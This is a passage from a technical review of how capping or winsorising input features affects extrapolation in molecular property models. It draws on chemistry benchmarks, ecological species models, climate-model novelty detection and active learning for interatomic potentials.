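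*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) shows how a search suffers when predictions stay near familiar values. Models trained on layered compounds with formation energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom were tested on compounds outside that range. The predictions of CGCNN, a graph network for crystals, clustered near the training range. No cap caused this clustering, but it would hinder a search much as a cap would, because the network could not single out unusually stable compounds. The study's own model predicted energies well outside the range and had an R² of 0.975, so the inputs contained enough information to tell the extreme compounds apart.

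Caps set inside the training range also remove differences between ordinary inputs. Peterman's software lets the user move both caps inwards by a chosen fraction of the training range. If a habitat variable ran from −1.2 to 2.4 in the training data, moving the caps by 10% sets them at −0.84 and 2.04. A site at 2.3 then gets the same prediction as one at 2.04, even though both values are within the sampled conditions. In a simulated landscape, Peterman found that tighter caps brought predictions closer to a flat level in unsampled areas but also flattened real variation in sampled ones.

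### Combinations that no molecule has

Winsorising caps each feature separately, without checking whether the capped values can occur together. With caps at three standard deviations, the 30-carbon chain enters the model with a carbon count of 19.5 and a Wiener index of about 733. That index falls between those of straight chains with 16 carbons (680) and 17 carbons (816), so it roughly matches a shorter chain than the capped carbon count does.

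This combination looks like branching to a model. *Mathematical aspects of Wiener index* (2015) gives the limits for structures without rings. For n atoms, the index is highest for a straight chain and lowest, at (n − 1)², for a star in which one atom is joined to all the others. With 20 atoms the limits are 1,330 and 361, though no alkane reaches the lower limit because carbon forms only four bonds. An alkane with about 20 carbons and an index of 733 would therefore be heavily branched. Branched alkanes generally have lower boiling points than straight ones, so a model that had learned this pattern would lower its predicted boiling point to account for branches that the molecule does not have.

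Capping each feature at its training minimum and maximum avoids unseen combinations of values for the alkanes, because the 15-carbon chain has the highest value on every feature. In a mixed training set, the largest Wiener index may come from a long chain and the largest mass from a small molecule with several iodine atoms. A new molecule that exceeds both maxima is then capped to a pair of values that no training molecule has. Transforming all the features jointly can avoid some of these combinations.

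With many features, the capped point can also lie far from the training data. Each standardised feature has a variance of 1, so with 1,613 features the mean squared distance of the training molecules from the centre is 1,613, and a typical molecule lies about 40 units (√1,613) away. If every feature is capped, the point lies at a corner of the ±3 box, about 120 units from the centre. Most of the box's 2¹⁶¹³ corners combine high and low values of features that normally rise and fall together.

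A real molecule is unlikely to have every descriptor at its cap, but it can have many there. If a giant molecule exceeds the cap of 3 on 500 descriptors and is typical on the other 1,113, its capped vector is √(500 × 9 + 1,113) ≈ 75 units from the centre. How unusual that is depends on how the 500 descriptors are correlated. If they all measure size and rise together, having all of them at 3 is about as unusual as having one of them at 3. If they are largely independent, no training molecule comes close to such a combination, and the training data barely constrain a network's prediction there.

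### Gaps inside the caps

Winsorising leaves an input unchanged if it is unlike the training data but exceeds no cap. Examples are the molecule at z = 2 and z = −2 on two features with a correlation of 0.95, and the 300-dalton molecule in the gap between fragments and drugs.

Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, tested how models behave in such gaps. They simulated a species that prefers a medium temperature and becomes more common as woodland cover increases. Their 1,000 samples covered the full range of both variables but left out some combinations. They fitted a regression built from smooth curves and a set of boosted trees. In the missing combinations, the regression continued its fitted trends, while the trees repeated the value from the last sampled conditions. The trees were inaccurate there when woodland cover was high, particularly at unfavourable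 temperatures. Capping at the training extremes would have changed neither model's predictions, because every value was within range.

Zurell and colleagues found a similar disagreement with real data on black grouse in Switzerland, using six environmental variables. The two models gave similar maps for 2001 but substantially different ones for a warmer climate in 2100, mainly where the conditions were new. The new conditions included values outside the sampled ranges and new combinations of values within those ranges, so caps could have reduced only part of the disagreement.

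Zurell and colleagues find the gaps by dividing each variable into five bins and marking any combination of bins without training data as new. Six variables give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which is manageable. With a full set of Mordred descriptors, this method would mark almost every molecule as new, for the same reason that almost all of them fall outside the convex hull.

### Slopes and rare counts in training

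The problems described so far arise at prediction, but a cap that changes training values also changes the fitted model. Capping is a deliberate form of censoring, in which a value is known only to lie beyond some limit. According to *Improved computational efficiency and stability when imputing censored covariates* (2024), a linear regression that ignores censoring has biased coefficients, inflated variability and unreliable hypothesis tests.

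Rigobon and Stoker (2003), in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias*, proved that with one feature the bias always makes the slope too steep. If the property rises with the feature, capping lowers the feature values of molecules beyond the cap but leaves their high property values unchanged, so these molecules pull the end of the fitted line upwards. With two features, the result depends on how closely they are correlated. The table gives the average errors in the fitted coefficients from Rigobon and Stoker's simulation, which used normally distributed features and capped only one of them, from above.

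| Share of values above the cap | Capped feature, correlation 0 | Capped feature, correlation 0.9 | Other feature, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.8% | −0.4% | +0.4% |
| 20% | +14.5% | −10.3% | +7.7% |
| 40% | +32.2% | −21.4% | +14.5% |
| 60% | +65.9% | −25.6% | +19.9% |

When the correlation is high, the model relies partly on the uncapped feature in place of the capped one, because the uncapped feature still varies among molecules beyond the cap. This matters when chemists interpret the model. Burns and Green recommend learning from a fastprop model through SHAP values, which estimate how much each descriptor contributes to a prediction. If one of two related descriptors has lost its extreme values, some of its contribution may be attributed to the other.

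For prediction alone, the steeper slope is less of a problem because it partly offsets the rise that the cap removes, although it also makes the line too steep for molecules within the caps. With caps at ±3, the effect is negligible for a normally distributed feature, because only about 0.3% of its values change, but it is large for counts that are rarely nonzero. With a single boron compound among 1,000 training molecules, the cap moves that compound from z = 31.6 to z = 3, and the fitted slope becomes about ten times as steep.

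Rigobon and Stoker also describe a case in which capping helps. Random measurement error in a feature makes the fitted slope too shallow, and the right amount of capping can correct the slope. This benefit doesn't apply to computed descriptors, because they have no measurement error.

Capping also erases the difference between one boron atom and five, and the same happens to elements that are much less rare. For a count that is 1 in a fraction p of the training molecules and 0 in the rest, the cap at three standard deviations is

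p + 3√(p(1 − p)),

which is at or below 1 whenever p is 10% or less. Any such count therefore becomes a yes-or-no feature if fewer than a tenth of the training molecules have a nonzero value.

Winsorising can also remove real differences between training molecules. Suppose 980 of 1,000 molecules contain no bromine, ten contain one bromine atom and ten contain two, and each atom adds 2 units to the property. The cap is 0.69 atoms, so the model receives the same bromine count for all twenty bromine compounds. If no other feature distinguishes them, its best prediction is an increase of 3 units for each, which is wrong by 1 unit every time. Adding more molecules in the same proportions would not help, because the cap would stay the same. Exempting such counts from the cap, as *Learning from Shader Program Traces* does, would preserve the difference between one and two atoms but leave extreme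 counts unlimited.

Biologists encounter the same problem with rare cell types. In *Analytic Pearson residuals for normalization of single-cell RNA-seq UMI data*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2021) scale counts of gene activity in individual cells. They subtract the count expected for each gene and cell, divide by roughly the square root of that expected count, and cap the result at √n, where n is the number of cells. In a set of 33,148 blood cells the cap is 182, far looser than 3. But if only ten cells use a certain gene and their average count is 20, their scaled value is about √(2n). The cap reduces it to √n, the value they would have with an average count of 10. Rare counts can be especially informative in such data. For instance, one gene that marks platelets has a low average only because platelets are rare in the sample, and Lause and colleagues consider it biologically meaningful.

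### Detection before capping

Winsorising can hide from users that a molecule is unusual. For the molecule with five boron atoms, an uncapped slope of 0.3 adds 47 standard deviations to the prediction, which few chemists would believe. With a cap at 3, the slope adds only 0.9, and the prediction may be closer to the truth, but it looks like any other.

Checks for unusual inputs can miss such molecules too if they run on the capped values. In the example with 20 training molecules, a new molecule at z = 6 has a leverage of 1.85, against a warning limit of 0.3. If the software caps z at 3 first, the leverage is

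(1 + 9)/20 = 0.5.

This leverage is still above the limit, but a molecule at z = 600 would now have the same value. With a cap at 2, both molecules would have a leverage of 0.25 and pass the check.

Multiplied by σ² = 0.25, the lower leverage correctly gives the variance of the capped prediction, 0.125, but it leaves out the squared bias of 0.81 that the prediction has if the trend continues. Ensemble disagreement also leaves out bias. In the earlier example of several networks whose slopes differ beyond z = 2, a cap at z = 3 reduces their disagreement at z = 24.8 from 1.1 units to 0.05, and it stays at 0.05 however far away the molecule is, because the networks all receive the same capped value.

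A range check can't flag anything after features are capped at the training extremes, because every value is then in range. Ecologists often map a score called MESS. GBIF's *Projection Uncertainty* explains that this score is negative for places unlike the training data. It becomes negative when some variable lies outside its training range, so after such capping it could never fall below zero, and the map would show no extrapolation.

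Capping first can also produce false alarms. *LUT-KAN* (2026) speeds up a type of neural network built from one-dimensional curves, each defined on a fixed interval, and counts how often inputs fall outside those intervals. When an earlier step capped the inputs at the upper end of an interval, many landed exactly on the boundary. The program counted these as out of bounds because it followed a common convention that excludes an interval's upper end. Including that end would put the same inputs in range, so the count depends on the convention instead of on how far the original inputs lay from the data.

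Peterman advises making an uncapped map first, checking it for unrealistic values, then applying caps and comparing the results. For a descriptor model, this means running the network twice on each molecule, which takes little time compared with calculating the descriptors. If the model was trained with caps, the uncapped run is useful only as a warning, because the network never learned from inputs beyond the caps. If the two predictions agree, the caps made little difference, though both predictions can still be wrong. If they differ widely, the answer depends mainly on an assumption about how the property behaves beyond the caps.

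## What tests of clipping have found

Running a model with and without caps shows how much the caps change the prediction for a particular molecule, but a measured value is needed to tell which prediction is better. A direct test of clipping would train the same model both ways and compare the errors on inputs well beyond the caps. Published tests rarely do this. The best-controlled comparison uses ordinary tabular datasets, in which few inputs are far from the training data. The chemistry papers that clip their descriptors mostly report results only for the clipped version.

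### fastprop and the 55 hydrocarbons

According to the fastprop README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *fastprop*, the optional ±3 cap is meant to aid extrapolation. Burns and Green turn the cap on in the example that uses the 55 polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, where the target is log P, the logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water.

In the benchmark on these molecules, fastprop reached an R² of 0.97 and a mean absolute error of 0.19. Linear regression on the same descriptors had an R² of 0.78 and an error of 0.59, and Chemprop had an R² of 0.59 and an error of 1.04. If the benchmark used the example's settings, every fastprop model in it had capped inputs, so the result would show that capping is compatible with a very good fit to 44 training molecules. It would not show that capping helped, because the benchmark compares different programs,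 and Burns and Green give no result for fastprop with the cap off. A further benchmark in their supplement has the same limitation, since it compares fastprop with Chemprop and with Transformer-CNN, a network that reads SMILES strings.

An uncapped run on these data would not have shown much either, because the split was random. Most test molecules were well inside the range of sizes in training, where a cap at three standard deviations changes relatively few descriptors. Each test set held about a tenth of the molecules, so circumcoronene, the largest molecule, had about a 10% chance of being tested in each of the eight repetitions and about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of never being tested.

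Log P also tends to rise with size among such hydrocarbons, so when circumcoronene was in the test set, capping its size descriptors would have tended to make the prediction too low. These data are closer to the case in which the trend continues, where capping does the most harm, than to the case in which the property levels off.

The first version of the CheMeleon paper, *Descriptor-based Foundation Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Burns, Zalte and Green, 2025), reports that the network predicted its Mordred descriptors with an average RMSE of 0.14 standard deviations. Burns and colleagues had already winsorised those descriptors at six standard deviations, so a prediction of 6 counted as perfect for a molecule whose true value was z = 1,000. The RMSE therefore does not measure how well the network predicts extreme values. Burns and colleagues attach little importance to it, because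 Mordred can calculate the descriptors exactly.

### fastsolv above 350 K

The solubility model fastsolv deliberately limits one input, temperature. Its predicted solubility stops rising steadily with temperature at about 350 K. Attia and colleagues chose this limit because many common solvents boil near that temperature, including tetrahydrofuran (339.1 K), ethanol (351.5 K) and acetonitrile (355.1 K). At ordinary pressure, ethanol is not liquid at 370 K, so a higher predicted solubility would have no practical meaning.

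The paper gives the reason for the plateau but not the mechanism. The cap built into fastprop could produce the plateau. For example, if the training temperatures had a mean of 305 K and a standard deviation of 15 K, a cap at z = 3 would fall at 350 K. A separate rule for temperature, or a network that had learned to level off, could give the same result.

This limit is based on knowledge about solvents, which the training data need not contain. Winsorising is usually meant to protect a prediction from a badly estimated slope. Here the slope is unusually well estimated, because Attia and colleagues trained the model to match both solubility and the rate at which it changes with temperature (Sobolev training). They estimated the true rates from neighbouring measurements of the same solution.

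It does not suit every solvent equally well. Toluene boils at about 384 K, so a chemist might reasonably ask about a solution at 380 K. By the van 't Hoff equation, the change in log S between temperatures T₁ and T₂ is

ΔH/(2.303R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂),

where ΔH is the heat absorbed when a mole of the solute dissolves and R is the gas constant. With a ΔH of 25 kJ/mol, log S should rise by 0.29 between 350 and 380 K, which nearly doubles the solubility. A complete plateau would miss this rise. The loss is still smaller than the model's typical error of 0.83 on new solutes in the SolProp test, so it would be hard to detect in the overall score.

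fastsolv is a good example of how to justify a cap, but its published tests do not measure the cap's effect on accuracy. The Leeds data contain only measurements near room temperature, and the SolProp results do not include a version of the model without the cap.

### The RealMLP ablation

The most informative experiment on clipping used general tabular data. Holzmüller and colleagues developed RealMLP and its default settings on 118 data sets, 71 for classification and 47 for regression, then tested them on 90 others. They split each data set at random ten times, using 60% of the rows for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

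In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure the change. Holzmüller and colleagues did this for the steps that prepare numerical features, using a simplified RealMLP and the 118 development data sets. The standard version combines scaling by the median and interquartile range (robust scaling) with the smooth clipping function. The table shows the increase in error relative to that version, with 95% confidence intervals. The error is the share of wrong labels in classification and the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the target in regression. They averaged each measure across data sets using a type of geometric mean, so a given percentage change counts about equally on easy and hard data sets.

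| Preparation of features | Increase in classification error | Increase in regression error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scaling and smooth clipping | 0 | 0 |
| Robust scaling alone | 0.5% (−0.4 to 1.4) | 9.5% (4.4 to 14.8) |
| Standardising and smooth clipping | 1.6% (0.9 to 2.2) | 1.2% (0.6 to 1.8) |
| Standardising alone | 2.1% (1.2 to 3.0) | 8.8% (3.9 to 13.9) |
| Quantile transform to a normal distribution | 2.3% (1.5 to 3.2) | 6.3% (5.5 to 7.0) |

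In regression, nearly all the benefit comes from clipping. Removing it raises the error by 9.5% with robust scaling and by about 7.5% with standardising (1.088/1.012 = 1.075). The choice between the two scalings matters much less, and without clipping robust scaling has no advantage. This suggests that clipping can help fastprop, which standardises its descriptors, without any change to the scaling.

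In classification, clipping lowers the error by only about 0.5% with either scaling. A likely reason is that a wrong label counts as one mistake however extreme the network's output, whereas a regression error can be any size and RMSE squares it.

The confidence intervals reflect the uncertainty from using only ten random splits. For regression, they are about ten percentage points wide for both unclipped versions and just over one point wide for standardising with clipping, so the unclipped networks' errors varied far more from split to split. A few rows with extreme feature values would produce this pattern, because they fall into the test set in some splits and into the training set in others.

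Unstable training could also produce this result. The clipping applies during both training and prediction, and an extreme row can do damage at either stage. Separating the two effects would require another version that clips only in training or only at prediction.

The ablation probably overstates the benefit of clipping somewhat, because Holzmüller and colleagues chose RealMLP's other settings on the same 118 data sets with clipping in place. They also ran a fairer test, applying robust scaling and smooth clipping to networks that other researchers had designed: a plain network, a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers) and TabR (which looks up similar training rows before it predicts). The percentages below are calculated from their reported scores, and a negative number means that the error was lower with scaling and clipping.

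| Network | Classification, development data | Regression, development data | Classification, other data | Regression, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −1.5% | +1.6% | +0.7% | −4.3% |
| ResNet | −3.8% | −0.5% | +0.9% | −1.7% |
| TabR | −3.6% | −3.8% | −2.8% | −3.0% |

TabR improved throughout, but the other two gave mixed results. The table compares clipping with a quantile transform, which also caps the features, so these differences do not measure the value of clipping itself. The results agree with the ablation in that the exact form of the limit matters less than having one, at least for regression.

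### Why random splits understate both gains and losses

A random split tests how a model handles outliers from the distribution it was trained on. The smallest regression set in RealMLP's development data has 3,338 rows, about 2,003 of them for training. By the formula 2/(n + 1), a test value of a continuous feature in that set has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the training range, and the chance is smaller in larger sets. Many of the values that smooth clipping changed most were therefore extreme but inside the training range, like the single boron compound with a z of 31.6.

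This makes the 9.5% a limited guide to how clipping will perform on new molecules. If a shift brings in many inputs beyond the caps, clipping could help far more than it did in these tests if the property levels off there, or make predictions much worse if the property keeps changing. Tests on random splits rarely reveal that harm.

The same applies to clipping RealMLP's outputs, which Holzmüller and colleagues found useful mainly when the settings were poorly chosen. In a random split, few true values lie outside the range of the training targets, so clipping predictions to that range can do little harm. In a search for molecules with record-breaking properties, clipping would prevent the model from ever predicting a record correctly.

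Holzmüller and colleagues say it is unclear how well their default settings carry over to distribution shifts or very small data sets, both of which are common in chemistry. Their smallest data sets had about 1,000 rows, while the hydrocarbon benchmark had 55.

### Foundation models with capped descriptors

Researchers have since applied clipping to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks such as TabPFN that make predictions for a new table without further training. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, on molecules.

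They standardised the molecular descriptors with the training means and standard deviations, then capped them at ±6. They did the same with the vectors that CheMeleon and two other pretrained networks produce for each molecule. They cite the CheMeleon paper for this preprocessing, but there the cap of six applied to training targets, and evidence for capping targets would not automatically support capping inputs.

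Across 58 benchmark tasks, TabPFN with capped Mordred descriptors was best, or statistically tied for best, on 67%. TabICL with the same descriptors was best or tied on 38%, a random forest on Mordred descriptors on 10%, and fastprop on 9%. None of these differences can be credited to the cap, because TabPFN and TabICL received the same capped inputs, and TabPFN and fastprop differ in almost everything else as well.

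The two foundation models also have different default settings for outliers in the data they receive. TabICLv2 has a threshold of 4.0, and TabPFN-2.6 has none. Ben Hicham and colleagues kept these defaults to test the models as an ordinary user would find them. TabPFN did better with Mordred descriptors, but the models' designs differ in so many other ways that the comparison does not isolate the threshold's effect. The proposed TabPFN preprocessing, which extends its scale linearly beyond the training data, is further evidence that developers have not agreed on whether to limit inputs.

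A cap at six standard deviations is much looser than fastprop's cap at three. If a feature is 1 in a fraction p of the training molecules and 0 in the rest, the value 1 has a z-score of √((1 − p)/p). This exceeds 3 if p is below 10%, but exceeds 6 only if p is below 1/37, or 2.7%. The looser cap therefore preserves more of the information in counts of uncommon atoms.

A looser cap also allows more extrapolation. In the example of a property that rises by 0.3 units per standard deviation and levels off at z = 2, a cap at 6 leaves an error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units at z = 24.8, compared with 0.3 units for a cap at 3. If the property kept rising, the looser cap would give the smaller error, 5.6 units instead of 6.5.

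The benchmarks were not designed to reveal such differences. Thirty of the 58 tasks come from MoleculeACE, which focuses on activity cliffs, pairs of similar molecules with very different activity. Two such molecules often have nearly the same descriptor values, which may all lie within the usual range, so clipping cannot make the pair easier to tell apart. Ben Hicham and colleagues also tested the models on fuels, polymers and polymer-solvent mixtures, but they split the fuel and polymer data at random.

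### Truncation, clamping and free extrapolation in ecology

Ecologists have faced the same choice for much longer, because they routinely project models into conditions nobody has sampled. A species distribution model relates records of a species to variables such as temperature and rainfall. Researchers then apply it to a future climate, or to a continent the species might invade.

MaxEnt, one of the most widely used programs for this, compares the places where people have recorded a species with a background sample of the landscape. It estimates the relative suitability of a site with conditions x as

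s(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …)/Z,

where the λs are fitted weights and Z is a constant that scales the result. Each f is a function of the environmental variables. It can be a variable itself, its square, a product of two variables, a step that switches from 0 to 1 at some threshold, or a hinge that is flat up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line.

Outside the sampled range, a step function stays constant, like a decision tree, while a linear function or a rising hinge continues its trend. MaxEnt exponentiates the sum of these functions, so a steady rise in the sum becomes exponential growth in suitability. Its usual output scale compresses the result to between 0 and 1, which hides the size of the growth, but the most extreme sites still rank highest.

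A user can deal with this in three ways:

- Under free extrapolation, the fitted formula applies everywhere.
- Clamping winsorises each variable at its training extremes.
- Truncation sets suitability to zero wherever a variable leaves its training range.

Suppose a species is most common at 22 °C, and its true suitability at temperature T is exp(−(T − 22)²/32). Ecologists have sampled only sites between 10 and 20 °C, and their model is accurate in that range. The table compares the three treatments at warmer sites. In the free extrapolation case, the model's exponent continues in a straight line above 20 °C, with the slope it has at 20 °C.

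| Temperature | True suitability | Free extrapolation | Clamping | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (edge of the data) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 24 °C | 0.88 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 0.14 | 3.08 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 35 °C | 0.01 | 5.75 | 0.88 | 0 |

Clamping is closest to the truth from the edge of the data up to about 27 °C, and truncation is closest above that. Free extrapolation is worst at 30 and 35 °C, but only because the model has the wrong form. With a squared temperature term and enough data to estimate it, the model would recover the whole curve. Relying on this is risky in practice, because data from one side of the peak give a poor estimate of that term.

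The choice between clamping and truncation matters much less if the sampled range includes the species' real limits. If the sites had run from 10 to 34 °C, suitability at the warm edge would have been 0.01, and the two methods would have given almost the same predictions beyond it. Their predictions differ most when the species is still common at the edge of the data. This is a particular risk with invasive species, because a coast or a mountain range may have stopped the species in its native region before the climate did.

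In simulations by Zurell, Elith and Schröder, boosted trees erred much as clamping does in the last rows of the table, because their predictions stayed flat where suitability had fallen. Clamping did restrain predictions in Peterman's simulated landscape, but the accuracy of a flat prediction depends on how the species' true response continues beyond the training range.

Truncation sets predictions far from the data to zero, which is a sensible guess for species because every species has temperatures it cannot survive. Most molecular properties have no such default. Predicting a boiling point of zero for a large molecule, for example, would only replace one error with another.

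### MESS, MOP and Shape

Ecologists also map how new the conditions are, so that readers can see which predictions depend on extrapolation. Three common scores correspond closely to the detectors chemists use and can be calculated for molecules in the same way.

The multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS) scores each variable separately and keeps the lowest score. For a value v above the training maximum, the score is

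100 × (max − v)/(max − min),

and the formula for values below the minimum mirrors it. Inside the range, the score is twice the percentage of training values on the smaller side of v, so the median scores 100. A 30-carbon chain, with training chains of 5 to 15 carbons, scores −150 on carbon count and −729 on the Wiener index. Its MESS is therefore −729, and the calculation also identifies the Wiener index as the main cause.

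MESS has the weaknesses of a range check. In the example with fragments below 200 daltons and drugs above 400, the new molecule of 300 daltons gets a clearly positive score of 67 because a third of the training molecules are lighter than it. The molecule with z = 2 and z = −2 on two strongly correlated features scores about 5, low but still positive. With 1,613 descriptors, the sign of the score also stops being useful, as with any range check, but its magnitude would still separate ordinary molecules from the 30-carbon chain.

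Mobility-oriented parity (MOP) measures the average distance from a new point to the nearest few percent of the training points. If that share is 10%, MOP compares the 300-dalton molecule with its three nearest neighbours among the 30 training molecules. The average distance is 113 daltons, against about 13 for a typical training molecule, so MOP detects the gap. MOP is a nearest-neighbour method whose number of neighbours grows with the training set.

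Shape divides the distance from a new point to the nearest training point by the typical distance of the training points from their centre, and expresses the result as a percentage. For the 300-dalton molecule, these distances are 110 and 160 daltons, which gives 69%. A new fragment of 145 daltons would score 3%. The user chooses the percentage above which to reject a prediction, and can truncate the map there.

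A good test of clipping should also report scores separately for inputs at different distances from the training data. An average over all test sites or molecules mixes many inputs that the caps hardly change with a few that they change completely.

### The comparison missing for molecular descriptors

None of the molecular results above compares the same descriptor model with and without caps at increasing distances from the training data. fastprop makes this experiment easy because the cap is a single setting. A researcher would train the network with and without the cap, using the same molecules and the same random starting weights, and repeat this with several sets of starting weights. The test set would need to include many molecules well outside the training data, for example the largest ones, held out of training. The researcher would group the test molecules by the distance of their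 uncapped descriptors from the training set and compare the two networks' errors in each group.

The outcome would largely depend on the choice of properties, so the experiment needs at least one that keeps growing with size, such as molecular weight, and one with a natural limit, such as the fraction of a drug that the gut absorbs. It should also report the median error and the share of very large errors, because a few extreme predictions can determine the RMSE. A version with caps at the training extremes would provide a simple software check, because those caps cannot change a random forest's predictions and any difference in its results would mean there was a mistake.

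The Leeds solubility data would be a good place to start testing caps, because the plain neural network in the *DISSOLVR* benchmark had an RMSE of 6.3 there, against 1.05 for the random forest. If that network ran without caps and extreme descriptor values caused its worst predictions, adding caps should bring its error close to the forest's. If the error stayed high, the cause would have to be something that winsorising cannot fix, such as unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

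## Refusing, changing the features and extrapolating by design

A model with winsorised features always returns a number, even for a molecule that resembles nothing in the training data. A user who does not trust that number can withhold it, measure the molecule instead, describe the molecule with features that stay in range, or use a model built to continue trends. Winsorising assumes that the property stops changing once a feature passes its cap, and most of the alternatives replace this with another assumption about what happens beyond the cap.

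### Refusing to predict and falling back

The simplest alternative is to refuse to predict when a detector flags a molecule. This assumes nothing about how the property behaves beyond the data, only that a missing prediction does less harm than a bad one. That is usually true for a regulator who can ask for an experiment, but often false in a search for new drugs or materials, where the chemist wants to know about the unfamiliar molecules.

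Some programs cannot stop when a model refuses to predict. A climate simulation, for example, needs a value for every part of the atmosphere at every step, so it needs a simpler model to fall back on. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation that divides the atmosphere into columns about 200 km wide and updates each one with physical equations. A neural network trained on a much finer simulation then adds a correction. Each corrected state is the input to the next step, so errors build up and can push the simulation into states that were not in the network's training data. When the corrections included wind, the simulation crashed after 38 simulated days.

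Sanford and colleagues therefore added a switch. The rate of change of a column x became

f(x) + η(x)·g(x),

where f is the physics, g is the learned correction and η is 1 for a familiar column and 0 for a novel one. One version of η was a range check on the temperatures at 79 heights. The other was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a column's weighted similarities to training columns and flags it if the total is too low. The table gives the errors relative to the finer simulation, averaged over time before comparison.

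| Simulation | Share of columns without correction | Temperature error (K) | Precipitation error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction always on (38 days) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 |
| Range check | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| SVM on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| SVM on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The best simulation switched off its correction about half the time. The range check prevented the crash and flagged almost as many columns as the SVM on temperature, but the result was far worse than physics alone. Timing seems to explain the difference. The network tended to overheat the tropics, and the range check caught this only after the columns were hotter than anything in the training data. By then the bias was in place, and it persisted. The SVM flagged the drift early enough to prevent the bias.

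A switch can also slightly increase error. A version of the correction without wind was stable on its own, and adding an SVM switch raised its temperature error from 1.86 to 1.97 K.

The main objection to a fallback is that it is only as good as the simpler model. Chemists using descriptor models seldom have an equivalent of the physical equations that hold for climate scientists in unfamiliar conditions, but a regression on one or two well-understood descriptors is a reasonable substitute. For the 30-carbon chain, dropping the Wiener index and keeping only the carbon count cut the standard error by more than a factor of ten.

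The tree with a Gaussian process in each leaf, from Andonovikj and colleagues, uses a switch for the opposite purpose. Its prediction in a leaf is

(1 − w)·ȳ + w·μ(x),

where ȳ is the leaf's average, μ(x) is the Gaussian process's prediction and w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input moves away from the leaf's training data. Far from the data, the tree therefore relies on the Gaussian process having learned a trend that continues.

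### Collecting data where the model extrapolates

If new labels are easy to obtain, the best response to a flagged input is often to label it and retrain. This works particularly well for machine-learning interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. When an arrangement is flagged, the software can run the slow calculation for that arrangement alone.

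Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, choose these cases with a score called the extrapolation grade. For a linear model with m features, the software picks the m training arrangements whose feature vectors form the m × m matrix A with the largest determinant, ignoring its sign. These are the most extreme and varied arrangements in the training set. For a new arrangement with feature vector b, it calculates

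(c₁, …, c_m) = bA⁻¹,

and the grade γ is the largest of the c values, again ignoring signs. The c values are the weights that express the new arrangement as a combination of the m chosen ones. If the model were fitted to those m alone, its prediction would be c₁E₁ + … + c_mE_m, where the Es are their energies. The grade is therefore the largest factor by which an error in one of these energies is multiplied in the prediction. A grade of 1 or less counts as interpolation.

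The same calculation works for the eleven alkanes with 5 to 15 carbons. With an intercept and the carbon count as features, the chosen molecules are the shortest and longest chains. The features of the 30-carbon chain equal −1.5 times those of the shortest plus 2.5 times those of the longest, so its grade is 2.5. Adding the Wiener index as a feature adds the 10-carbon chain to the chosen molecules, and the weights on the chains of 5, 10 and 15 carbons become 11, −25 and 15. This redundant descriptor raises the grade tenfold to 25, much as it inflated the standard error. An error of 1 unit in the value for the 10-carbon chain would now move the prediction by 25 units.

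Novikov and colleagues use two thresholds for the grade. Above about 2, the software saves the arrangement for labelling but lets the simulation continue. Above about 10, it stops the simulation, labels a selection of the saved arrangements, retrains the model and starts again.

In one example they simulated 108 aluminium atoms at 900 K, starting from a model trained on only 10 arrangements. At first the simulation stopped after a few steps. By the 58th round the software had added 225 arrangements, and the simulation completed all 10,000 steps without needing another. The error in the forces on a separate validation set fell only from 13.5% to 12%. An average error can therefore hide most of the benefit, which came from removing the rare failures that end a simulation.

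The grade also tracks error reasonably well. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues, 2022) tested it on copper and found no structures with a low grade and a large error, though some with a high grade had small errors. Errors stayed modest up to a grade of about 10. Ensemble disagreement worked equally well but required training several models. The two-threshold method is still in use, for example for sodium chloride in *Long-range machine-learning potentials with environment-dependent charges enable predicting LO-TO splitting* (2026).

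For most molecular properties, getting a label requires making the compound and measuring it, which can take weeks. Computing the grade also requires at least as many independent training examples as features. With 1,613 descriptors and only 1,000 molecules, the matrix A cannot be built, so a chemist would first have to select a smaller set of descriptors.

### Features that stay in range

Many descriptor values are extreme because of how the descriptor grows, and a chemist can choose features that grow more slowly. The mildest change is to take logarithms. The 30-carbon chain has a z of 24.8 on the Wiener index but only 3.4 on its logarithm. Unlike a cap, the logarithm also keeps different values for chains of different lengths. Logarithms help much less with rare counts. In the boron example, replacing the count x with log(1 + x) lowers the z of five atoms only from 158 to 82.

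Replacing feature values with their ranks also caps them, because any value above the training maximum gets the same rank as that maximum unless the software extends the scale.

Changing the feature also changes the trend that a model extrapolates. The table shows four predictions of the molecular weight of the 30-carbon chain, based on the chains of 5 to 15 carbons. The first two are straight-line fits to a single feature. The true weight is 423 daltons.

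| Method | Assumption beyond the data | Predicted weight (daltons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener index | weight grows with the cube of chain length | about 1,200 |
| Logarithm of the Wiener index | weight grows with the logarithm of chain length | 289 |
| Perfect model, capped at 15 carbons | weight stops growing | 212 |
| Weight per carbon, capped at 15 carbons, times 30 | weight per carbon stops changing | 425 |

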